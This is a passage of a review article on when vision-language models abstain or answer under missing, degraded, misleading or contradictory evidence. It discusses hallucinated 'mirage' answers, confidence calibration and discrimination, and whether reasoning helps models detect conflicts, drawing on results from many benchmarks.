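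The models failed in different ways, though. Qwen3-VL-4B abstained on 31.7% of the conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B gave unsupported answers to 51.9%. An unsupported answer doesn't reconcile the evidence, so a low abstention rate doesn't by itself show that a model is weighing one source against another.

### When the image never arrives

The evidence that models abstain when information is missing is much less consistent. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate.

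Asadi and colleagues call such a response a mirage. They counted a response as a mirage if GPT-5, acting as judge, found that it neither mentioned the missing image nor showed uncertainty. Across the 20 subject categories, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

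The companies' chat products detected the missing image more often than the same models did through developer APIs. But when the prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment, the chat products produced mirages at similar rates.

*Seeing Is Solving*, by Croteau and Heffernan, found almost the opposite. The study used 376 middle-school mathematics problems whose figures contain information missing from the text. Six models, in versions dated August 2024 to July 2025, attempted each problem three times with the figure and three times without it. Without the figure, every model declined in at least 95.4% of its attempts, and Grok 4 declined in 98.9%.

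The answer format probably explains much of the difference. In the mathematics study, every response had to include a field stating whether the problem was solvable, so the model had to address that question. Asadi and colleagues asked about the missing image as if it were there and, in their main test, gave no other instructions. The tax study shows how large the effect of format can be. GPT-5 mini abstained on 1% of the contradictions when solving but flagged 77% when it had to judge the input.

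The solvability field may also have encouraged models to decline in general, since they declined in 7% to 32% of attempts even when the figure was present. But those rates are far below 95%, so the models were clearly responding to the missing figure as well.

The kind of question could also affect whether a model declines to answer. If a geometry problem doesn't give the length of a side, a model can't calculate the answer without making up a number. But it can answer a question about a skin lesion with a familiar diagnosis, which sounds plausible even without a picture. Neither study tested the two kinds of question under the same prompt, so the size of this effect is unknown.

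Most models in the mathematics study were older, but their age can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 declined to answer in 97.7% of its attempts when the figure was missing, but in an example from Asadi and colleagues, the same model identified a nonexistent picture as Saturn and cited its prominent rings.

### Guessing from the question

Some questions about images can be answered without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, without the images. It answered 829 correctly, or 48%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options. This may help explain why Sonnet 4.5 answered so many of MM-AQA's masked MMMU problems, since the wording and answer choices can provide clues even when the diagram doesn't.

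GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model works differently when it behaves as though an image is present. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes two forms of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist and answers from that.

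To separate the two, they measured how much the question alone helps a model find the right answer:

PHI = log *p*(right answer | question) − log *p*(right answer | bare prompt)

A positive score means that the right answer is more probable with the question than with the bare prompt "What is the answer?" The small open model Ovis2.5-2B averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro. If the score uses natural logarithms, the question made the right answer about 3.3 times as probable. On a set of radiology questions the average was −0.41, so the text made the right answer less probable. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages on the radiology questions come mostly from imagined images.

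Ben-Levi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models to predict which answers given with an image present were mirages. They trained some of them on pairs of answers to near-identical questions about the same image, then tested them on a separate set of answers. Linear classifiers that used the models' main internal pathway were right 57% to 75% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But the researchers had labeled an answer a mirage if the model gave nearly the same response without the image, so the label also covers cases where the model read the image properly but would have guessed correctly without it. The existence of two forms is therefore still a hypothesis, as they acknowledge.

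### Partly damaged images

When an image is damaged but not missing, answering is often reasonable, because what remains can be enough to get most answers right. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph contains a particular object. With no image, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, close to chance. With three-quarters of the image blacked out, it was still between 76% and 81%.

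In another version, the models could also reply "unknown". Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 0% of the questions with no image, 5% with a mostly black image and 81% with heavy random noise over the whole image. The figures for Gemma-3-12B were 0%, 9% and 78%. Both models usually abstained when noise covered the image and answered when there was no image, the reverse of the usual pattern.

Both models treated the two kinds of damage sensibly. Without the "unknown" option, they were right at least 80% of the time on the mostly black images but at most 60% on the noisy ones. They were clearly wrong to keep giving definite answers when there was no image. The other five models, all smaller, chose "unknown" at most 16% of the time in any condition.

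These results may explain why, in MM-AQA, Sonnet 4.5 abstained less on images with missing parts than on a category that included dark and blurred ones. Black patches leave the rest of the image intact, which may be enough for an answer, while noise, darkness and blur damage every part. The comparison is imperfect, because spotting an object in a photograph is much easier than reading a diagram with its labels covered.

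Lan and colleagues also covered only the object in question. When the black patch followed the object's outline, Qwen3-VL-32B still reported seeing the object 90% of the time. This fell to 74% with a rectangular patch, probably because the outline and surroundings had helped the model identify the object. Reporting the original object was harder to defend after the researchers replaced it with an unrelated one, but the model still did so 35% of the time.

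### Missing and misleading documents

A missing document differs from a missing image because the model may know the answer without the document. Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* by keeping only questions that four open models got wrong without reference material. Their benchmark, VLM-DeflectionBench, has 2,775 questions, most of them about a picture. In one, the picture shows a coral snake and the question is what it eats.

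The model receives either no reference material, only the right material, a mix of right and misleading material, or only misleading material. The misleading passages and images resemble the right ones but don't provide the answer. Under the standard prompt, the model is supposed to answer only if it is confident and otherwise abstain.

In the published results, 18 of the 19 models abstained more often when they had only misleading reference material than when they had none. GPT-5 abstained on 1.5% of the questions with no material and on 61.2% with only misleading material, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 7.5% to 76.1%.

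This doesn't show that models handle contradictions well. If every passage is about the wrong animal, the passages lack the answer, like the paragraphs in SQuAD 2.0, and there is no correct passage for them to contradict. A model with no passages still has the picture and its own knowledge, which were enough for GPT-5 to answer 23.7% of the questions correctly.

When GPT-5 was given a mixture of right and misleading material, which is closer to a real conflict, it abstained only slightly more often than with the right material alone (15.0% versus 14.3%), while its rate of wrong answers doubled from 12.6% to 25.5%. More abstention would not have been ideal either, since the right answer was available.

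Moratelli and colleagues also varied the prompt for four models. The table compares how often the models abstained when the prompt didn't mention abstaining and when it gave the strictest instruction, which was to refuse if they had any doubt.

| | No material, no instruction | Misleading material, no instruction | No material, strictest prompt | Misleading material, strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
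| Claude Opus 4 | 32.7% | 87.5% | 97.8% | 92.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 33.3% | 57.6% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| Keye 1.5 8B | 4.5% | 21.0% | 82.3% | 77.2% |
| Ovis2 16B | 9.6% | 5.7% | 89.5% | 62.3% |

With no instruction, three of the four models abstained more on misleading material than on missing material. With the strictest prompt, all four abstained more on missing material. Prompt wording can therefore change which of the two kinds of failed evidence leads to more abstention. MM-AQA compared its categories under a prompt with severe penalties for errors, and a milder prompt might have produced a different ranking. But the tax study found more abstention on missing facts under a mild prompt, so the pattern doesn't always depend on a severe one.

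Strict prompts can also make models less accurate when they have only the right material. Under the strictest prompt, Mistral Small 3.1's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 13.3%, and Claude Opus 4's fell from 52.4% to 40.0%.

Many of these results fit a distinction between input with a visible gap and input that never arrived. A tax case with no income has a visible gap, as does a set of passages about the wrong snake. When an image never arrives, the only clue may be that the question refers to one, and models often answer unless something in the prompt makes them consider whether they can. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference for video, where GPT-6.1 Terra declined far more often with a black clip than with no clip. The masked MMMU problems fit less well, because Sonnet 4.5 answered most of them despite the obvious gaps.

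The table groups the main results by the kind of evidence that failed.

| Evidence | Models | Prompt or answer format | Abstained | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Absent** | | | | |
| Number missing from tax case | Six models, 2025–26 | Return null if undetermined | 27–92% | Sadowski and Chudziak |
| No image, open questions | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others | No added instructions | Under 40% on average, including uncertain answers | Asadi and colleagues |
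| No figure, mathematics | GPT-4.1, o3, Grok 4 and three others | Must state whether solvable | 95–99% | Croteau and Heffernan |
| No image, yes-or-no questions | Qwen3-VL-32B | "Unknown" offered | 0% | Lan and colleagues |
| No reference material | GPT-5 | Answer only if confident | 1.5% | Moratelli and colleagues |
| No reference material | Claude Opus 4 | Refuse if any doubt | 97.8% | Moratelli and colleagues |
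| **Degraded** | | | | |
| Image three-quarters black | Qwen3-VL-32B | "Unknown" offered | 5% | Lan and colleagues |
| Image under heavy noise | Qwen3-VL-32B | "Unknown" offered | 81% | Lan and colleagues |
| **Misleading** | | | | |
| Only misleading material | GPT-5 | Answer only if confident | 61.2% | Moratelli and colleagues |
| Only misleading material | Claude Opus 4 | Refuse if any doubt | 92.2% | Moratelli and colleagues |
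| **Contradictory** | | | | |
| Conflicting facts in tax case | Four accurate models | Return null if undetermined | 0–15% | Sadowski and Chudziak |
| Two of three media replaced | Ten models, 2024–25 | Abstention listed as a choice | 5–44% | Al Nazi and colleagues |
| All three media replaced | Ten models, 2024–25 | Abstention listed as a choice | 15–81% | Al Nazi and colleagues |

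## The view that models are miscalibrated

If a model abstains only when its confidence is low, it will answer from bad evidence whenever that evidence doesn't lower its confidence. On this view, a missing page lowers the model's confidence, but a conflicting note barely changes it. Madhusudhan and colleagues argue that miscalibration limits the models they tested more than poor reasoning does, partly because extra rounds of checking did not help. Ortiz (2026) makes a similar argument about video in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, where a model's confidence changed little when it received fewer frames.

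### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Formally, for every confidence level *c*:

P(answer is right | confidence = *c*) = *c*

For example, 80% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

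ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

Discrimination is separate from calibration. A model discriminates well if its right answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking scores 1 and random ranking scores 0.5.

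The ten invented cases below show why the difference matters. Two models answer questions about annual reports. Both answer correctly on the six intact reports. In the other four, a note contradicts the table, so any answer counts as wrong.

| Case | Evidence | Answer | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | Right | 99% | 60% |
| 2 | Intact | Right | 98% | 60% |
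| 3 | Intact | Right | 98% | 60% |
| 4 | Intact | Right | 97% | 60% |
| 5 | Intact | Right | 96% | 60% |
| 6 | Intact | Right | 96% | 60% |
| 7 | Contradictory | Wrong | 93% | 60% |
| 8 | Contradictory | Wrong | 92% | 60% |
| 9 | Contradictory | Wrong | 91% | 60% |
| 10 | Contradictory | Wrong | 90% | 60% |

Model A is badly calibrated. Its average confidence is 95%, but only 60% of its answers are right, so its ECE is 0.35. With a threshold of 80%, it gives all ten answers, including the four wrong ones. However, its AUROC is 1, because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Raising the threshold to 95% therefore makes the model give only the six right answers and abstain on the other four cases.

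Model B is perfectly calibrated, since it is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time. But its AUROC is only 0.5, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A threshold of 60% or lower accepts all ten answers, and a higher one rejects them all.

Rescaling the confidence figures has the same limitation, because it doesn't change their order. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical image models, recalibration cut ECE by 54% to 77% but left AUROC almost unchanged. A better threshold would be enough to make vision-language models abstain if they resemble Model A, but they need a better source of confidence if they resemble Model B.

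### Confidence signals in MM-AQA

Madhusudhan and colleagues tested four ways of using confidence to decide when a model should abstain. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. In the second, self-consistency, Sonnet answered each question ten times, and the researchers counted an abstention unless more than half the answers agreed. In the third, P(True), Sonnet estimated the probability that its own answer was correct. The fourth used token probability, the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer. Sonnet's developer does not release these probabilities, so the researchers used Qwen 2.5-32B-VL for that method.

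The table shows accuracy on intact questions, abstention recall and the Matthews coefficient, for which 1 is perfect. Every method except self-consistency uses the threshold that gave the best coefficient on the test questions, so those results are best cases.

| | MMMU: accuracy | MMMU: recall | MMMU: Matthews | Documents: accuracy | Documents: recall | Documents: Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
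| No abstention | 60.6% | 0% | – | 66.7% | 0% | – |
| Stated confidence | 60.7% | 5.5% | 0.113 | 60.0% | 76.6% | 0.368 |
| Self-consistency | 49.0% | 17.3% | −0.109 | 41.4% | 69.2% | 0.083 |
| P(True) | 29.3% | 84.9% | 0.111 | 35.1% | 84.7% | 0.119 |
| Token probability (Qwen) | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

On documents, Sonnet's stated confidence was a fairly good guide to when it should abstain. The best rule was to abstain unless Sonnet gave its answer the maximum confidence rating. This rule withheld answers to 76.6% of the damaged questions and, by calculation from the published abstention rates, about 19% of the intact ones. Under the same ordinary prompt but without a confidence rating, Sonnet had abstained on only 17.0% of the damaged questions. Sonnet was therefore closer to Model A than to Model B on documents.

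Sonnet's confidence on MMMU was a weak signal of whether a question had an answer, though the researchers conclude that it was uniformly high either way. At the threshold in the table, the method caught only 14 of 253 damaged problems. But Sonnet gave less than the maximum rating to 59% of the damaged problems and, by the same calculation, to about 34% of the intact ones. Abstaining whenever Sonnet gave less than the maximum rating lowered the Matthews coefficient to 0.068, mainly because it also discarded many right answers.

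The other methods failed for different reasons. Self-consistency measures whether an answer is stable, which doesn't show that the evidence supports it. If Sonnet answers from the figure rather than the contradictory note every time, all ten answers agree. P(True) caught most of the damaged questions but also rejected about half of the right answers. Token probability was the least useful, since no threshold did better than abstaining on everything. That result comes from a different model, so Sonnet's token probabilities might have worked better.

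The contradictory notes are the best evidence for the miscalibration view. Sonnet gave less than full confidence to only 34.1% of the items with these notes, which is far below the rate for blurred figures and only a little above the rate of about 19% for intact documents.

### When images and videos degrade

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in the same model. Two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, had to identify the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous degraded the photographs in six ways, including blur, glare and darkness, at three levels of severity.

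Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. Its token probability detected errors much better than its stated confidence did. Under the strongest motion blur, the AUROC was 0.96 for token probability and 0.57 for stated confidence. Under the strongest glare, the figures were 0.91 and 0.69. Some of the other comparisons rest on very few errors. The model made only one mistake on the clean photographs, so the AUROC there depends entirely on how that answer ranked. SmolVLM rarely stated a usable confidence, so Ferdous could not make the same comparison for it.

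In severe darkness, both signals failed. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about the same as random guessing, while its stated confidence fell by 3 percentage points and its token probability by 6. The AUROC for token probability dropped to 0.62, which is not clearly better than chance with so few photographs. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, with an AUROC of 0.54. A threshold on either signal would have let through many wrong answers.

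Recalibrating Qwen2-VL on clean photographs made its calibration worse in severe darkness. The model had been right more often on clean photographs than its confidence suggested, so the adjustment raised its confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean photographs but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe darkness.

The results of Ortiz's video study are often less damning than its conclusion. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with six. It stated its confidence in each answer, and Ortiz withheld answers when that confidence was below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.71, Ortiz kept answers to 63.7% of the questions in the run with up to 18 frames, and 9.4% of those answers were wrong. With six frames, the same threshold kept answers to 53.7% of the questions, and 9.3% of those were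 wrong.

Ortiz argues that confidence fell too little, because the model lost two-thirds of the frames while its median confidence stayed at 0.9. But frames from the same video overlap, so losing two-thirds of them doesn't remove two-thirds of the information. A calibrated model's confidence should fall by as much as its accuracy. This model's average confidence fell by 3.2 points, nearly as much as its accuracy, which fell by 3.8. The threshold also kept the error rate steady by letting through fewer answers, as a good threshold should. In Ortiz's example of overconfidence, a question about how one dog holds down another, the model gave its wrong answer with a confidence of 0.70, so the 0.71 threshold would have withheld it.

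A separate test of token probability supports Ortiz better. When the model received frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability it assigned to its chosen answer fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%.

Averages can also hide what happens on individual questions. Muhamath (2026), in *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B 176 sequences of five images, with each image hiding more of the area needed to answer the question than the one before. In 92% of the sequences, the model's confidence rose at least once when it should have fallen. Random confidence values would do so in about 99% of sequences, since only one of the 120 possible orders of five values is a steady decline. Within a single question, the model's confidence hardly tracked the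 loss of evidence.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured how much a model's output changes when the relevant part of an image is blurred:

VSI = KL(output with clear image ‖ output with blurred image)

KL divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. Across six open models and three benchmarks, the blur had almost no effect on 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark. On a set of these questions, classifiers trained on the models' image encoders could still detect the blur in 72% to 79% of cases.

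An unchanged answer can be justified if the rest of the image supports it. Wrong answers are more worrying. Zhang gives six examples in which three models were all wrong with more than 99% confidence, including cases where they denied that a visible object was present. Blurring the relevant area hardly changed their output, and almost any confidence threshold would let these errors through.

Six selected examples don't show how common such errors are. When Zhang compared error-detection signals across 18 combinations of model and benchmark, confidence (the probability of the model's chosen answer) was still the best signal in ten.

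### When documents conflict

Most of these tests concern degraded evidence. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) measured models' confidence when the evidence was contradictory. They gave six open language models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with two web pages, one supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. The models had to answer yes or no, and the researchers used the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer as its confidence. The table shows averages across the models.

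| Documents supplied | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 | 0.665 |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 0.057 | 0.813 |
| Incorrect only | 42.5% | 0.456 | 0.477 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5% | 0.084 | 0.754 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4% | 0.168 | 0.654 |

The results with only the incorrect page are the worst, but the prompt told the models to answer from the supplied text, so some of those errors came from following instructions. The conditions with both pages are a better test, and in these confidence fell too little to match the drop in accuracy. Compared with the correct page alone, adding the incorrect page after it lowered accuracy by 9 points and confidence by 5, while adding it before the correct page lowered accuracy by 20 points and confidence by 6.

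Reversing the order of the two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes when the correct page came first and no when it came second. Its confidence was almost 100% both times, so no useful confidence threshold would have stopped the wrong answer.

Qwen3.5-9B was much better calibrated. Adding the incorrect page lowered its accuracy by 11 to 13 points and its confidence by 10 to 11, and its ECE stayed at or below 0.035 in both orders. Overconfidence about conflicting documents is therefore common among these models but not inevitable.

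The confidence scores also did not capture all the useful information. When the incorrect page came first, answering only the half of the questions with the highest confidence scores raised average accuracy by 7.6 points. Han and colleagues then trained a detector to find confident errors using the confidence scores and the content of the question and pages. Combining the detector with the confidence scores raised accuracy by about another 10 points.

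### What miscalibration leaves unexplained

Calling a model miscalibrated describes its behavior without explaining it. If Sonnet is too confident about contradictory notes, we still need to explain why a note lowers its confidence less than a blurred figure does. Confidence also doesn't always fall when evidence is absent. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models with a blank image, an unrelated image or no image in place of a mammogram. The medical model MedGemma kept choosing a diagnostic category with about 95% confidence, although "none of the above" was the correct option.

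A model's stated confidence may also depend little on how it reached its answer. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested Qwen3-VL-4B and a version trained for better calibration. They hid increasing amounts of each model's reasoning from it before it stated its confidence. Confidence fell modestly at first, then rose again when all the reasoning was hidden. A larger model with the same calibration training had a low ECE of 0.081, yet was more confident without access to its reasoning than with it.

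Yang and colleagues point out that a model could achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty. It would not need to check whether the evidence it was given supports the answer. Training that improves calibration might therefore do nothing to solve the problem of contradictory notes.

Even accurate confidence doesn't determine when a model should stop answering. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied confidence separately from the threshold for acting on it in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of factual multiple-choice questions correctly when it had to choose an answer. Its raw confidence was too high, but its AUROC was 0.90, so it resembled Model A. When the prompt allowed it to abstain and urged caution, it declined 56.6% of the questions, as if its confidence threshold for answering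 were about 77%.

Kumaran and colleagues also changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B to raise or lower its confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% of the time at the highest. This supports one part of the miscalibration view, that confidence affects whether a model abstains. A model will therefore tend to answer when contradictory evidence leaves its confidence high.

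But the threshold depends heavily on the prompt. The researchers told Gemma to abstain when its confidence was below a given level. With the wording that had worked for GPT-4o, it abstained less than 5% of the time until that level reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases and chose the most effective, which made Gemma abstain on every question when the level was 100%. The questions were the same, so Gemma's failure to abstain under the first wording doesn't show that it was confident in its answers.

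An unsuitable threshold can explain much of Sonnet's behavior on documents, because its stated confidence identified most of the damaged questions that it otherwise answered. It explains less of Sonnet's behavior on the contradictory notes. About two-thirds of its answers about them had the maximum confidence rating, so no threshold on that scale could separate those from answers to intact questions.

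It is also unclear how many of those ratings were mistaken, since MM-AQA counts a confident answer as wrong even if the model was right to trust the document over the note. The health questions avoid this problem because each has a known answer, and most of the models were still too confident on them.

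## The view that models cannot reason their way to the defect

Sonnet 4.5 gave about two-thirds of its answers on the contradictory notes with full confidence. One possible cause is that the model never worked out that the notes conflicted. On this view, models abstain when a page is missing because noticing a gap takes almost no reasoning, but they answer when sources conflict because finding a contradiction takes several steps, any of which can fail.

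### The steps to a contradiction

Suppose again that someone asks for third-quarter sales and the table on page 12 lists $4.2 million. This time, no other page gives a figure for that quarter. According to page 30, sales doubled from the third quarter to the fourth, and page 41 lists fourth-quarter sales of $7.2 million. Together, they imply third-quarter sales of $3.6 million.

The model first has to find the conflicting claims, and it can answer the question without doing so. If page 12 were missing, the model would discover the problem when its search for the figure failed. Here the search succeeds. The model finds $4.2 million, which is all it needs for a reply, and nothing in the task leads it to check pages 30 and 41.

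If the model does read all three pages, it has to work out whether they describe the same thing. Page 30 might use calendar quarters while the table uses the company's financial year, or it might cover only European sales. The model will report conflicts that don't exist if it overlooks such differences, and miss real ones if it assumes them too readily.

Finally, the model has to judge that the claims cannot all be true. It must halve $7.2 million, compare the result with $4.2 million, and decide whether "doubled" could be loose wording. A rise from $4.2 million to $7.2 million is only 71%, so the claims conflict. If page 41 had given $8.1 million instead of $7.2 million, most readers would accept "doubled" as rounding.

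The contradictions in MM-AQA usually require less than this. The note comes with the question and contains a conflicting claim about the same item, so the model hardly has to search or calculate. But it can still be difficult to judge whether the two claims are incompatible. In the DETR example, the note describes a later revision of the document, and a layer could be one color in this version and gray in the next. A model that reasoned carefully might conclude that both claims are true. The reasoning view therefore fits scattered or indirect conflicts better than it fits the notes that produced the original finding.

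### Finding indirect and scattered conflicts

*MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) tested whether models could find indirect conflicts between two passages. The researchers took groups of connected facts from a public database and had a language model write facts that conflicted with them. They then turned the original and conflicting facts into separate passages.

In a "single-hop" conflict, one statement contradicts another directly. A "multi-hop" conflict appears only when the reader combines several statements. For example, one version puts the Brazilian town of Novo Jardim in the state of Tocantins. In the other, Tocantins borders Mato Grosso, which contains Novo Jardim. The reader has to realize that the town can't be in both states.

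Five models from 2023 and 2024 detected an average of 65% of the conflicts, but they correctly identified all the conflicting parts in only 41% of cases. Multi-hop conflicts were harder on both measures. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 detected 68% of the conflicts, while GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, detected 84%. o1 often reported no conflict in ambiguous cases, and it missed multi-hop conflicts in particular.

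Some of o1's misses may have been defensible. In one type of case that Lee and colleagues call ambiguous, one passage states that A consists of B, and the other that A has C and B is not part of C. Both passages can be true if A contains B and C separately. The benchmark also includes only pairs of passages with at least one conflict, so a model that always reported a conflict would get a perfect detection score.

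*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test with a much larger search. It gave models 700 memos containing 2,500 statements and asked which memos contradicted relationships established elsewhere. Fifteen memos did. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol read all the memos at once, it returned exactly the right set 44% of the time. When it had software that let it work with the memos as files and run commands on them, it succeeded every time, at half the cost.

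Even the 44% may understate how well the model detects contradictions, because missing one memo counts as complete failure. A model with an independent 95% chance of finding each conflict would find all 15 only 46% of the time. So a strong 2026 model can find scattered contradictions if someone asks it to look and gives it a good way to keep track of them. The tax study also supports this, since models that answered contradictory cases flagged most of them when their task was to check.

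### Reading every fact and combining them wrongly

Models can fail even when all the facts are in one image. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models a grid of up to eight cards. Each card listed an item's cost, weight, color, type and compatible items. With eight cards, the model had to choose three compatible items that stayed within two budgets and satisfied rules about color and type. Only one of the 56 possible combinations met all the requirements.

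Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when shown one card at a time, but it found the valid combination in only 19.75% of the eight-card problems. Its success rate rose only to 33.5% when it received the same facts as text, so difficulty with images explains only part of the failure.

Four smaller models could usually find the right cards but often failed to judge which facts fit together. When the prompt described the three items and asked only for their labels, the models were right 66% to 98% of the time. When they had to work out which items satisfied all the rules, they were right 6% to 12.5% of the time.

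This is only indirect evidence about contradictions, because the cards don't contradict each other and choosing among 56 combinations is much harder than comparing two sales figures. The nearest equivalent is a version in which the items only had to be compatible. The same four models succeeded at that version 12% to 48% of the time.

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models recognize that a view of a room is unreliable. In some computer-generated images, one object hides at least 95% of another, and the question might be where the hidden object is. Other images show two similar objects from an angle that makes their apparent sizes misleading, and the question is which is larger.

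The researchers measured abstention recall and also precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were on unreliable views. No model exceeded 55% on both measures for either kind of view. Gemini 3.0 Flash came closest on hidden objects, with a precision of 62% and a recall of 51%. GPT-5-mini's recall was only 8%. For misleading angles, Gemini 3.0 Flash abstained on 6% of the questions and went by the misleading appearance on 68%. (Abstention is not clearly right in those cases, since other clues in the image can sometimes reveal the true sizes.)

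The models generally did well when asked whether an object was visible, so they could often tell when one was hidden. A test with the misleading angles suggests that they rarely question the view they have. When GPT-5.4 had to choose the most informative of five views, it was right 70.9% of the time. In another version, it saw the misleading view first and could choose a better one only if it abstained from answering. It abstained on 16.7% of the questions. When it did, it chose the right view about three-quarters of the time, as calculated from the published rates.

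### Whether more reasoning helps

If weak reasoning is the main cause, more reasoning should make models abstain more often on damaged evidence. In MM-AQA, ordinary step-by-step prompting had almost no effect. Madhusudhan and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to break each problem into logical steps and avoid unsupported assumptions. With that instruction, it abstained on 1.6% of the damaged MMMU problems, compared with 1.2% without it.

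Sonnet's abstention recall rose to 62.8% under a different prompt, which required it to identify which evidence was present and which was missing before deciding whether to answer. Its accuracy on intact problems was 64.3%, compared with 68.0% under the ordinary step-by-step prompt. Both prompts call for written reasoning in a single response, so the gain seems to come from what the model reasons about.

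The second prompt also makes clear that the model may decline, which probably accounts for some of the increase but can't easily account for all of it. The error-penalizing prompt also gives permission to decline, but when the researchers combined it with step-by-step reasoning, recall reached only 47.6% and accuracy was 60.7%.

The prompt about missing evidence was less successful on documents, where it raised recall from 15.7% to 82.8% but lowered accuracy on intact questions from 67.8% to 46.4%. A model told to look for missing evidence can nearly always find some detail the document leaves out. The researchers don't break down this prompt's results by type of damage, so it may not have helped with the contradictory notes, where nothing is missing.

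Training a model to reason can also reduce abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models from early 2025, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It was lower even on mathematics and science problems with essential information removed, although reasoning training usually improves accuracy in these subjects.

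When the researchers allowed s1.1 to reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. DeepSeek's model followed the same trend, while results for o1 were mixed. The models often expressed doubts in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. In those cases, they had at least raised the possibility of a problem, so failure to find the defect can't be the whole explanation.

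Tests of newer models mostly agree. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models on questions about features added to the video game Minecraft after a cut-off date, with and without reference documents from before that date. Thirteen of the models could run with reasoning on or off. Without the documents, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of those models, by an average of 14 percentage points, and significantly increased it in none. With the documents, the effect varied between models.

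When models stopped abstaining, they often denied that the feature existed. Given older documents and a question about copper horse armor, Qwen3 32B reasoned that the game had no such item, so the armor would provide zero armor points. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure because an item missing from old documents may have been added since. But the model had identified the item as unfamiliar. The finding about reasoning depends partly on how the researchers classify such denials, and it changes under a looser rule that counts them as abstentions.

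*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of instructions for robots, found that six models abstained 41.3% of the time overall when the object in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when it was unclear which object the instruction meant. It also found that GPT-5.4 abstained less as its reasoning effort increased. Similarly, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that reasoning made Qwen models slightly less likely to abstain on medical questions. Models may not need strong general reasoning to abstain. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters, trained specifically to abstain, matched or outperformed much larger models on unanswerable questions.

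These tests mainly concern missing, outdated or ambiguous information, and the evidence on conflicts is more favorable to reasoning. In MAGIC, prompting models to make the comparison in stages improved detection by up to 39% over a simple yes-or-no question. On the eight-card problems, explicit reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate from 5.6% to 48.2%. Reasoning seems to help when the task is to find a conflict or satisfy several rules at once, but a model asked to answer a question can use the extra reasoning to build an answer.

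### One round of checking or three

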